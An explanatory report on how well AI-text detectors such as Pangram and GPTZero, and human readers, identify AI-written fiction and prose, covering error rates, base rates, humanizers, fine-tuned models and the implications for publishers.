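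The models in Epoch AI's test were current in June 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on a large collection of texts from 24 public datasets, and it caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Much of that collection predates the newest models, so the researchers also assembled 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after the detectors' training ended, including some by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. So far, there is no sign that better models escape detection simply by writing better. But 200 stories are limited evidence when companies replace their models every few months, and one of the twelve researchers works for Pangram.

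### Choosing which mistake to make

Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off using the same passages on which they measured its errors. They did this to show each program at its best and because, they say, the companies do not disclose their own cut-offs. This method improved Originality.ai's results in particular. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and the best cut-off for novels was 0.0032, because it gave many AI-written excerpts scores near zero, only slightly above those of the human ones. A publisher without these test results would have had no reason to suspect a book that scored 0.01.

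At a cut-off of 0.5, across all genres, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 and 16% of those by GPT-4.1. Pangram missed between 1% and 3%, depending on the model, and GPTZero between 0.3% and 3%. Chicago Booth's own summary, *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, also reports miss rates without tuned cut-offs, giving 10% to 40% for Originality.ai. The product looks much worse in these figures than in the results for tuned cut-offs.

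By mid-2026, Originality.ai seemed to have the opposite weakness. In Epoch AI's test, it caught almost all the plainly prompted AI text but flagged a tenth of the human fiction as AI-written. A company could produce this change just by making its detector more sensitive.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first set a "policy cap", a limit on how many false accusations they can accept, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, a detector could wrongly flag at most nine of their 1,992 human passages. Under that cap, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of the AI text. Originality.ai missed under 1% of Gemini's passages but 23% of Claude Opus 4's. RoBERTa missed more than 99%.

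GPTZero missed 100% of the AI passages because it exceeded the cap on false flags by about five passages. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, or about 14, and gave them such extreme scores that moving the cut-off anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 made no difference. It could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. When Jabarian and Imas raised the cap to 1%, GPTZero passed, and its miss rate fell to between 0.2% and 3%.

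A cap of 0.5% means accusing up to five of every 1,000 honest novelists. That may be tolerable if a flag leads an editor to phone the author and ask how she wrote the book, but it is much harder to defend if the publisher automatically cancels her contract. The Authors Guild argues that a publisher should never cancel a contract or withdraw a book based on a detector alone, and that doing so would breach the contract. It also wants publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full chance to respond.

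### What a perfect score proves

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. Pangram and GPTZero each flagged none of 165 human-written fiction passages. A detector that wrongly flags 1.8% of such passages would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.982 to the power of 165), so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any false positive rate up to about 1.8%. If the rate for passages also held for books, a publisher that checked 1,000 human-written novels could wrongly flag as many as 18.

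Even that calculation is slightly optimistic, because it treats the passages as independent. If a detector tends to misread either all of a writer's work or none of it, Epoch AI's fiction test is effectively a sample of 33 writers, and 0 errors out of 33 is compatible with an error rate of almost 9%. The right upper limit probably lies between the two figures.

Larger samples lower the ceiling on the false positive rate. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 human novel excerpts in the Chicago audit, which would put the ceiling at about 0.3%. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents they were confident people had written, and it flagged none, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. That result is very strong, but fiction was only one of the genres tested, alongside student essays, peer reviews, news and academic writing.

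All these tests used passages of roughly 500 to 1,000 words, so none of them measured the error rate for a complete novel.

A more basic objection to testing detectors on old texts is that the detectors may have been trained on them. Most old texts are public, and the companies that train detectors need old public texts as examples of human writing. Very Fine Print's *Scanning for Pangram errors* describes the worst case, a program that labels anything it recognises from before ChatGPT as human and everything else as AI. Such a program would score very well on a test built from Project Gutenberg, but it would flag every new novel as AI, including those written by people.

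Private documents avoid this problem because a detector is very unlikely to have seen them in training. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, GPTZero flagged almost no essays. By 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. A detector that merely recognised famous old texts could not have produced that pattern. The researchers also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, a complaint critics had made about earlier detectors. However, they counted an essay as flagged only when GPTZero called it AI-written with high confidence, so the results are weaker evidence for an editor who treats every doubtful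 verdict as a flag.

The false positive rate that matters most to publishers, the one for new fiction by living authors, is the hardest to measure. Old texts, public or private, can't show how often a detector misjudges people writing now, who may have picked up some of a chatbot's habits. But a tester who collects new novels can't be sure that people wrote them. Desai and colleagues had this problem when they used Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as a detector on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Gemini flagged 0.5% of them, or about four. These may be human-written articles that Gemini misjudged or AI-written articles that Pangram missed.

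### How common AI-written novels are

How far a publisher can trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written books among those it checks. The best evidence comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who scanned 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They drew a random sample, balanced by genre and release date, from books that had sold at least a little, and obtained the complete texts from authors, libraries and shops. One of the five biggest American publishers supplied daily sales figures.

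The study found substantial AI text, meaning an AI share above 25%, in 20% of the novels. Another 17% had some AI text, and 63% had none. The proportion changes fairly little with the cut-off: 25% of the novels had an AI share above 10%, and 15% had one above 50%. None of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether it contained AI text.

The novels with substantial AI text sold poorly on average. They made up 20% of titles but only about 12% of sales and 11% of revenue during the launch period, up to 90 days after release. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and the most successful one earned $643,000 in a year. The number of books on sale grew much faster than reader spending. Novels without any detected AI text earned less per title in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of the eight genres.

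Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) quotes the results from a random sample of over 50,000 titles. The detected share was roughly zero through 2022, then 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The AI books attracted fewer readers and lower ratings than the rest.

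Several differences help explain the gap between 20% and more than half. Reimers and Waldfogel scanned previews of about 1,000 words, not whole books, and counted any book in which they detected AI text. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had done the same, their figure would have been 37%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also averaged over more than three years, during which AI use rose steeply, and left out titles that had hardly sold, which probably removed many AI books. They covered only fiction, while Reimers and Waldfogel looked at Amazon's e-books more generally, including travel guides and other nonfiction.

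A publisher that follows the rankings to find a self-published hit to buy is most interested in new arrivals. In the most recent quarter, 31% of the new arrivals in each genre's top 25 had substantial AI text. The share was only 10% among the best-selling 5% of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned. No comparable measurement exists for manuscripts that come through agents, and their share could be far lower.

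### What a flag is worth

The table shows how likely a flag would be to be right if a publisher checked 1,000 books with a detector that catches 99% of the AI-written ones. That chance is the number of AI-written books flagged divided by the total number flagged. The base rate, or share of books that are AI-written, is either 20%, roughly that of self-published genre fiction, or 1%, a guess at that of a cautious agent's client list. The false positive rates are the 0.5% cap from the Chicago audit and the 10% that Epoch AI found for Originality.ai on fiction.

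| Base rate | False positive rate | AI-written books flagged | Human-written books flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 198 of 200 | 4 of 800 | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 198 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 71% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 67% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 9% |

The first and third rows show the same detector with the same error rates, but a flag is almost certainly right in one and wrong a third of the time in the other. In the last row, ten out of every eleven accused authors are innocent, even though the company selling the detector could truthfully advertise that it catches 99% of AI-written books.

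When the base rate is low, the reliability of a flag depends heavily on the exact false positive rate. Epoch AI's test found 0 false positives out of 165, which is still consistent with a true rate of 1.8%. At that rate, a flag on the 1% list would be right only 36% of the time. At one in 3,200, the upper limit from the test by Desai and colleagues, the same flag would be right 97% of the time. Pangram made no mistakes on human writing in either test, but a publisher who has seen only Epoch AI's smaller test has much less reason to trust it with an agent's clients.

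There is some circularity in using 20% as a base rate, because Chakrabarty and colleagues measured it with Pangram 3.3. If the detector makes mistakes, the measured share includes some human-written books and leaves out some AI-written ones. Given the two error rates, a short formula corrects for this:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

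If a detector flags 20% of novels, and has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 1%, the estimated share written by AI is 19.8%. If the false positive rate were 10% instead, the estimate would fall to 11%, and people would have written nearly half of the flagged novels. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for version 3.3, but a publisher relying on that figure would be taking the company's word for it.

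Flag rates for earlier books are better evidence that the error is small. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human books should flag about 10% of the books published before ChatGPT, yet Reimers and Waldfogel detected almost none, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found very few in early 2023. Human authors may have since begun to write more like chatbots, which would raise the flagged share without anyone using AI. But NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose over the same period from about 100,000 a month to over 300,000. A change of style would not explain that rise, so most of the increase in flagged books is probably due to AI use.

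Publishers rarely check books entirely at random, and suspicion raises the base rate of AI text among the books they check. Suppose readers' complaints about a novel like *Shy Girl* had already convinced an editor that there was a 50% chance it contained AI text. A flag would then be right 99.5% of the time if the detector's false positive rate were 0.5%, and 91% of the time if it were 10%. However, this assumes that the complaints and the flag are independent evidence. Readers and detectors both respond to style, so an author who naturally uses many similes and lists of three could draw both complaints and a flag.

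The same difficulty affects second opinions. On the list with a base rate of 1%, a book flagged by the detector with a 0.5% false positive rate has a 67% chance of being AI-written. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags it, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance rises to 99.7%. But if the second detector also flags half of the human-written books that the first one wrongly flagged, the chance rises to only about 80%. A publisher could measure how often two commercial detectors wrongly flag the same human-written novels by running both on the novels it published before 2022.

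## What happens to detection when AI text is rewritten or human text is polished?

Detectors that rarely miss text straight from a model do not always do as well once the text is reworked. Much of the evidence comes from short scientific abstracts. In one test, two leading detectors caught most AI text, but almost none of it after a single pass through a rewording service. The same detectors flagged many human-written abstracts that a model had only polished. An author who rewords AI text to hide its origin may therefore be less likely to be flagged than one who uses AI to polish her own writing.

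### AI-generated and AI-assisted text

A text is AI-generated if a model drafted it, and AI-assisted if a person drafted it and a model then edited the wording. Assistance seems to be more common. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change text the user had supplied.

Pangram describes two ways human and AI writing can mix in its technical notes. A novel with one pasted AI chapter has a boundary that a detector can look for. If someone writes a brief restaurant review and asks ChatGPT to add detail, the result has no such boundary, because the words are the model's while the meaning still comes from the human draft. Thai, a research scientist at the company, sees more of this entangled writing as people and models revise documents together over several rounds.

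Testers also disagree about how much editing makes a text AI-assisted. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even in a dataset where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so a few changed commas and synonyms wouldn't count. Edited human text was also the hardest kind for the best general-purpose models to classify. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate in a sample of 860 documents, judged the prose correctly in 81% of edited human texts, compared with at least 96% for every other kind.

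### Abstracts before and after a humanizer

Humanizers are commercial services that reword AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. According to *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper by Pangram researchers, these services multiplied after a 2023 Google study showed that a paraphrasing program could get AI text past most detectors then available while keeping its meaning. The sellers advertise mainly to students, and some target marketers who publish hundreds of AI blog posts.

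Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one of these services, which advertises more than 22 million users. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three versions of each. It refined the abstract on its own, refined it with the full article as context, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers scored all the texts with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, ran them through the humanizer and scored them again. They counted a text as flagged if it scored 0.5 or more.

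| Share of texts flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| Refined with the article to hand | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| Written afresh from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |
| All AI rewrites, after the humanizer | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

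Before the rewrites went through the humanizer, Pangram missed 19.4% of those based on older abstracts and 13.5% of those based on recent ones, while GPTZero missed 44% and 38%. Most of Pangram's misses were refined abstracts, in which some of the author's own wording may have survived. It missed under 3% of the abstracts the model had written afresh, which is consistent with its low miss rates in other tests. After the rewrites went through the humanizer, both detectors missed at least 96% of them. A lower cut-off would probably not have helped Pangram, since its average score for the humanized versions of recent abstracts had dropped to 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

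Combining detectors would not have helped much either. Even if Pangram and GPTZero had never caught the same abstract, together they would have flagged only about 7% of the humanized rewrites. Karr and colleagues also tried a small general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, as a detector. It still flagged most of the humanized text, but it also flagged 47% of the originals from 2013 to 2015, so its results were of very little use.

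These results come from academic abstracts of 25 to 500 words, not fiction, and they cover only one rewriting model and one humanizer. A whole novel would give a detector many more chances. If a humanizer got 97% of windows past Pangram, an AI-generated novel of 300 windows would still contain about nine flagged ones. At one false flag per 1,000 human windows, most human novels would have none, so nine would stand out. But an editor could not distinguish this book from one whose author had polished a few scenes with a chatbot. The calculation also assumes that Pangram performs the same on chapters of a novel as on abstracts.

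Humanizing may also damage the writing. In the experiment, the average text grew from 180 words to 229 and its vocabulary became more repetitive. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten texts kept their scientific meaning. In January 2025, Pangram audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that its detector caught text from the fluent tools more often than text from the clumsy ones. If that still holds, a humanized novel that passes the detector may read badly enough for an agent to reject it anyway.

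### Human writing that a model has polished

Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after Gemini had refined only their wording. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what a publisher wants to know. If it wants to know whether AI was used on the prose, 80% is a fairly good detection rate and the remaining 20% are misses. If it allows polishing and wants to know who wrote the book, the detector has wrongly flagged four out of five authors who followed the rules. In an appendix, Karr and colleagues warn against treating the 80% and the 96% as error rates of a single test. The first is calculated by counting a refined abstract as its author's work, and the second by counting the same abstract as AI text.

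Suppose 100 authors have a model polish their own work, and another 100 put AI text through a humanizer. At the rates for recent abstracts, Pangram would flag 80 authors in the first group and about three in the second, so nearly all the flagged authors would have written their own drafts.

The researchers told the model to rewrite each abstract and make at least some changes, so the results probably overstate the risk for an author who asks only for spelling and grammar corrections. A separate "AI-assisted" label would still not have protected everyone, because at least a quarter of the refined older abstracts scored 1.0, the top of Pangram's scale.

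Pangram has since claimed, according to The Decoder, that Pangram 4 can tell lightly polished text from fully generated text. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports that the company tested it on student writing edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini. It labelled 0.01% of these texts fully AI, compared with 0.18% for its predecessor. Those edits may have been much lighter than Gemini's rewrites of the abstracts. The figures also leave out texts that received the milder "AI-assisted" label. A publisher who adds up all the windows not labelled human, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did in their scan of self-published novels, would still count AI-assisted passages.

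If a detector flags 64% to 80% of refined passages, as in the results for abstracts, a human-written novel run entirely through a model could show an AI share close to the 78.4% that Pangram reported for *Shy Girl*. Ballard's editor could therefore account for the whole score, but only by having a model reword most of the book. Abstracts are a poor stand-in for horror fiction, and the comparison does not show that this happened.

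### Why the flags on recent originals are not a false positive rate

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With a sample of that size, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. Pangram flagged 15% of the originals from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. These are false positive rates only if none of the authors used AI, and nobody knows whether that's true, since by 2023 any of them could have asked ChatGPT to improve a draft.

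The pattern across subjects suggests that many had. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent abstracts in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. If theology's ordinary style misled the program, it should also have flagged some of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged none. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, describes a similar change at the *Pan African Review*, where a contributor had argued that detectors penalise African writers for their careful, formal English. Pangram flagged none of the 150 sampled articles from before 2024. The share rose in 2024 and climbed steeply over the next two years.

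Style can also drift without AI. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) trained an older statistical method on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020. The method attributed 15.1% of the 2020 sentences to language models, though ChatGPT didn't come out until two years later. That method is much cruder than Pangram's, so the result doesn't show that drift explains the recent flags. AI use is the likelier explanation for most of them, but some may well be mistakes.

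### Models trained on one author's books

A humanizer reworks text that a model has already written, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples so that it writes in a different style from the start. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied the effect of fine-tuning on literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Their subject was copyright, and they used detectors to help explain why readers preferred some passages to others.

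Researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same brief, along with 20 excerpts from the author being imitated. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, and took one passage from each fine-tuned model. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which.

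When the models worked only from the brief, the trained writers preferred the human passages for quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while general readers preferred the AI passages by odds of 1.8 to one. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained writers chose them about 58% of the time for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose them 70% and 80% of the time, respectively.

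Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from the prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second. The study had 30 fine-tuned passages, so 3% is a single passage and the true rate could be as high as 17%, which would still be a severe drop from 97%. The researchers counted a passage as flagged only if it scored at least 0.9, so a lower cut-off might have caught a few more.

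Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the habits that both detectors and trained readers pick up on, particularly clichés. Among trained readers, passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like were less likely to win their comparisons. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link in the prompted passages and 1.3% in the fine-tuned ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This only partly supports the explanation, because all three style features they measured accounted for only about a quarter of the link in the prompted passages.

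The result suggests that text can evade a detector and still read well. It also goes well beyond Epoch AI's imitation test, in which a model saw five passages by an author and the detectors missed at most 5% of the resulting fiction. A novelist with a long backlist has enough text to train a model on her own style, while a debut author would have to use someone else's. Cost would not deter either of them, since training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. That figure excludes the work of turning short passages into a coherent novel.

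There seems to be no published test of Pangram 3.3 or Pangram 4 on passages of this kind. In June 2026, Ren and colleagues were still citing the 3% from the original study as evidence that detectors can fail. Pangram's publicised figures for version 4 cover ordinary AI text, humanizers and polished student writing. The 3% therefore applies to the detectors of 2025, and it is unknown how much they have improved on fine-tuned fiction since then.

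### The arms race

Ren and colleagues argue that the timing favours the person who wants to evade detection. Once a company releases a detector, it stays the same until the next version. Anyone with access to it can see how it scores a text and respond at once. The company needs longer because it must discover what people are doing, collect examples and retrain the detector. It can't simply train on the texts customers submit, since they aren't labelled as AI or human.

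In one test, a model reworked AI-written scientific abstracts specifically to get past a detector. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the reworked ones. Detectors can also miss text from newly released models, even when no one is trying to evade them. Shortly after the model's release, Pangram identified only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on abstracts from older models.

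But companies retrain their detectors too. The 34% came from Pangram 3.2, and version 3.3.2 did far better on the same model's abstracts. Detection of humanized text has also improved after retraining. The *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* reproduces a table from a company paper in which GPTZero caught 35% of humanized text and Pangram caught 73%, rising to 94% after the company trained it on humanizer output. The company reports 98.83% for Pangram 4 across 13 common humanizers.

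Pangram's own tests need some caution. When the company announced version 3.2 in February 2026, it reported catching humanized text four times as often as version 3.1 had. Karr and colleagues then tested version 3.2, and it caught less than 4% of their humanized rewrites. Both results can be true, because the researchers used one humanizer on short academic texts and the company used its own collection. But a publisher can't assume that a rate measured on 13 humanizers will hold for another one, or for an updated version of one of the 13. By the time Karr and colleagues presented their results in August, Pangram had replaced version 3.2 twice. Their result may no longer describe the current detector, and only an independent test of Pangram 4 on the same abstracts would settle it.

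Neither side has to win permanently. Ren and colleagues give the theoretical limit for any detector:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of human texts a detector passes and the share of AI texts it flags. The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two kinds of writing are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If TV were 0.8, no detector could exceed 90% balanced accuracy, and if it were 0, none could exceed 50%, the same as guessing. In the experiments, a detector trained on suitable examples could still separate human and AI abstracts almost perfectly after the reworking. So the reworked text still contained traces of AI, and the 27% reflected a detector that had not yet seen this kind of text.

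Ren and colleagues propose judging texts in batches. One humanized abstract may look human, but hundreds from the same tool tend to resemble one another, and a program that retrains on the whole batch can pick them out without knowing in advance which are AI. This approach caught 93.3% of the reworked abstracts. A large publisher or a busy agency with thousands of submissions might be able to use it, at least if many authors rely on the same few tools, but an editor with one manuscript could not. The researchers add that detectors need fresh, verified human writing to learn from, which is expensive to obtain.

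Unlike most emails and essays, a published novel remains available for anyone to test again years later, with detection software that has caught up with the tools its author used. That might deter an author with a reputation to lose. It helps the publisher much less, because the publisher needs to know before signing the contract and might otherwise find out from a journalist after the book is out.

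### When a revised AI draft becomes the author's own

Rewriting AI text does not always disguise it. Suppose a novelist has a model draft a chapter, dislikes it and spends six months replacing nearly every sentence. At some point the wording becomes hers, and a detector that then classifies the chapter as human is right about the prose, even though a model wrote the first draft.

Desai and colleagues separate a text's prose from its ideas, by which they mean its events, claims and organisation. Their collection includes stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 judged the prose to be human in 96% of a sample of these stories, which is correct, since it is built to assess prose. Some general-purpose models could also identify where the ideas came from. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98% of cases, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%,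 so publishers should be cautious about relying on such a verdict.

One view is that a text belongs to the person who decides what it should say and takes responsibility for every line. On this view, the model is like a good editor, and a novelist is still the author after an editor reworks her sentences. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, observes that people who use a model as a writing assistant find their posts scored as 100% AI, although the posts don't feel that way to them. Karr and colleagues similarly argue that, in academic work, a score shows traces of a model in the wording but cannot measure how much of the thought or effort was the author's.

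People who hold the opposing view care more about the words themselves and who readers believe wrote them. Whitcomb doesn't object to people enjoying AI writing but considers it fraud to present it as one's own. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* quotes Max Spero, a co-founder of Pangram, asking why he should read a newsletter that its author didn't bother to write. This argument is stronger for fiction than for a research abstract, because an abstract reports work done elsewhere, while the sentences are a large part of what a novelist sells.

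Pangram's technical notes compare AI paraphrase with one writer paraphrasing another without citation. The comparison favors an author whose draft a model has reworded, because the substance is still hers. But it counts against an author who rewords a model's draft, since changing another writer's sentences doesn't make the story one's own. A consistent rule would have to treat both cases alike, and neither the share of words changed nor a detector's score can provide one. The order of events also matters, but it soon becomes hard to reconstruct. Friedman points out that writers can use AI at any stage of revision, so a chapter may pass between author and model several times.

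For a publisher, the more workable test is what the author agreed to. If the contract or the editor asked her to disclose AI drafting and she didn't, she misled the publisher, however thoroughly she rewrote the draft. If nobody asked and the contract required only "original" work, an author who spent six months rewriting a model's chapter could believe in good faith that her work was original.

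## Can editors and readers recognise AI-written fiction by reading it?

Readers accused *Shy Girl* of being AI-written months before Hachette withdrew it, although several people at the publisher should have read it more closely than most buyers did. Dale Shaw, in The New World's *In an AI age, how can you tell if fiction is human?*, asks whether the staff failed to notice anything or noticed and didn't care. Experiments make the first explanation plausible without ruling out the second. Most people can't tell AI text from human text by reading it, but some people who use chatbots heavily for writing can, at least with short articles. Thousands of buyers are far more likely to include such a reader than half a dozen editors are.

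### The signs readers saw in *Shy Girl*

Other readers added to Wall's complaints about adjectives, similes, lists of three and overused words. The Courier's *'Shy Girl' by Mia Ballard* mentions stilted dialogue. The Post's *‘Shy Girl’ controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* (2026) takes examples from the frankie's shelf video, including a group of three describing the position of a door latch, constant use of the word "sharp", and baffling formatting. One Goodreads reviewer was sure the book was AI-written, but said the style would cause a headache even if it wasn't.

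The most detailed reading by a professional is *Dog Eat Dog*, by chandlerks, a novelist who has twice judged the Shirley Jackson Awards and read stacks of psychological horror to do so. For chandlerks, the main sign was that the prose could be compressed without losing anything. For example, when Gia sees a cage and asks whether her captor has a dog, a block of text that adds nothing new separates the question from the answer. The novelist guesses that a model wrote most of the sentences and Ballard devised the plot and characters. But chandlerks hardly noticed the verbal patterns while reading, and would not have reached this view with any confidence if other people had not already accused the book of being AI-written.

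Such features are weak evidence in a single book because models learned them from human writing. A feature's value as evidence depends on how much more common it is in AI-written novels than in human ones. Suppose 60% of AI-written horror novels are full of similes, but only 20% of human ones are. If 20 of every 100 horror novels are AI-written, 12 of those 20 will be full of similes, and so will 16 of the 80 human ones. People would have written most of the simile-heavy novels, even though the feature is three times as common in AI writing.

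Finding several signs together is weaker evidence than it seems, because a human writer who likes ornate prose will tend to use more adjectives and more similes. A long novel also gives a critic many examples to cite. A 90,000-word novel with one simile every 300 words contains 300 of them. A critic would have to count the similes in comparable novels from before ChatGPT to show that 300 is unusual.

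### Most people are close to guessing

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises earlier research on how well people recognise AI text. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, accuracy was between 50% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The participants were judging self-presentations, such as dating profiles, not stories. In another study, people could not distinguish the output of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry did worse than chance, at 46.6%, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

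Participants did a little better in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024), correctly identifying 57% of texts. They recognised 61% of the human texts but only 53% of the AI ones, so they tended to assume that a person had written what they read. An editor with the same accuracy would miss nearly half of AI texts and still suspect many honest authors.

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can tell AI writing from human writing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and judged which was human. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, and they improved. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Editors mostly work without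 feedback too, because nobody tells them whether a manuscript they rejected for sounding like ChatGPT was in fact written by it.

### Heavy users of chatbots do much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found a group of readers who could identify AI-written articles very accurately. They took 150 non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's o1-Pro, then a new and more capable model, wrote those in the last two batches, and for the fifth the researchers told it to avoid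 the signs readers had said they looked for.

Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing judged the first batch. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, and rated their confidence at four out of five. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing judged all the batches. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-Pro. It labelled none of the 150 human-written articles as AI, a result compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%.

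But the five were not typical heavy users. One had stood out in a pilot test. To find more, Russell and colleagues tested ten people who often used chatbots and had professional experience of writing or editing, and kept the four who scored at least 90% on the first batch. Results from that batch overstate the group's accuracy, because the researchers used it to choose them. But on the remaining 240 articles, the vote was wrong only once.

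Individual readers were much less reliable than the vote. The five readers caught an average of 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. One reader treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and missed every AI article in the last batch because o1-Pro used both. Another wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch. An agent who judged 1,000 manuscripts, ten of them AI-written, as accurately as these readers did on average would flag about nine AI-written books and 55 human ones, so only about one in seven of the flagged books would be AI-written.

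The vote worked better partly because the readers looked for different things. One noticed that the models kept inventing experts called Emily or Sarah, while another listened for quotations that nobody would say aloud. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the group's explanations. The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word, whereas the experienced ones knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". But human authors use those words too, and vocabulary came up in 31% of the explanations for false accusations.

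### Tests on fiction

Russell and colleagues tested fiction in their pilot, using 30 stories from a Reddit forum and 30 AI counterparts. Four inexperienced readers caught 62.5% of the AI stories on average. The published averages imply that the one experienced reader caught about 29 of the 30. However, the test was easy because the Reddit writers used "u" for "you", capitals for emphasis and swear words, and the models did not. Readers would not have these clues in a copy-edited novel.

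AI writing seems to be harder to recognise in polished fiction. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a public test in August 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* (aicentral) reports that Lawrence and three other established authors wrote four of the stories and ChatGPT 5 wrote the rest on the same subject. Readers could not reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite*. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, warns that models do best at very short fiction and that their work deteriorates as it gets longer. The human authors also normally write long series, so the form was less familiar to them. The result therefore applies more to a sample page than to a whole novel.

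A reader who knows an author well can still fail to tell her prose from an AI imitation. The novelist Vauhini Vara tested this with a model that Tuhin Chakrabarty had fine-tuned on her work. The model was given descriptions of passages from a novel she had not yet published and wrote its own versions, and Vara asked people who knew her to pick out hers. Karan Mahajan, a novelist and writing teacher who has been her friend for decades, could not do it, as the two discuss in Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like*. In Chakrabarty's earlier experiments, trained writers had come to prefer fine-tuned AI prose, and they said afterwards that the result had shaken their confidence in their own taste (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*).

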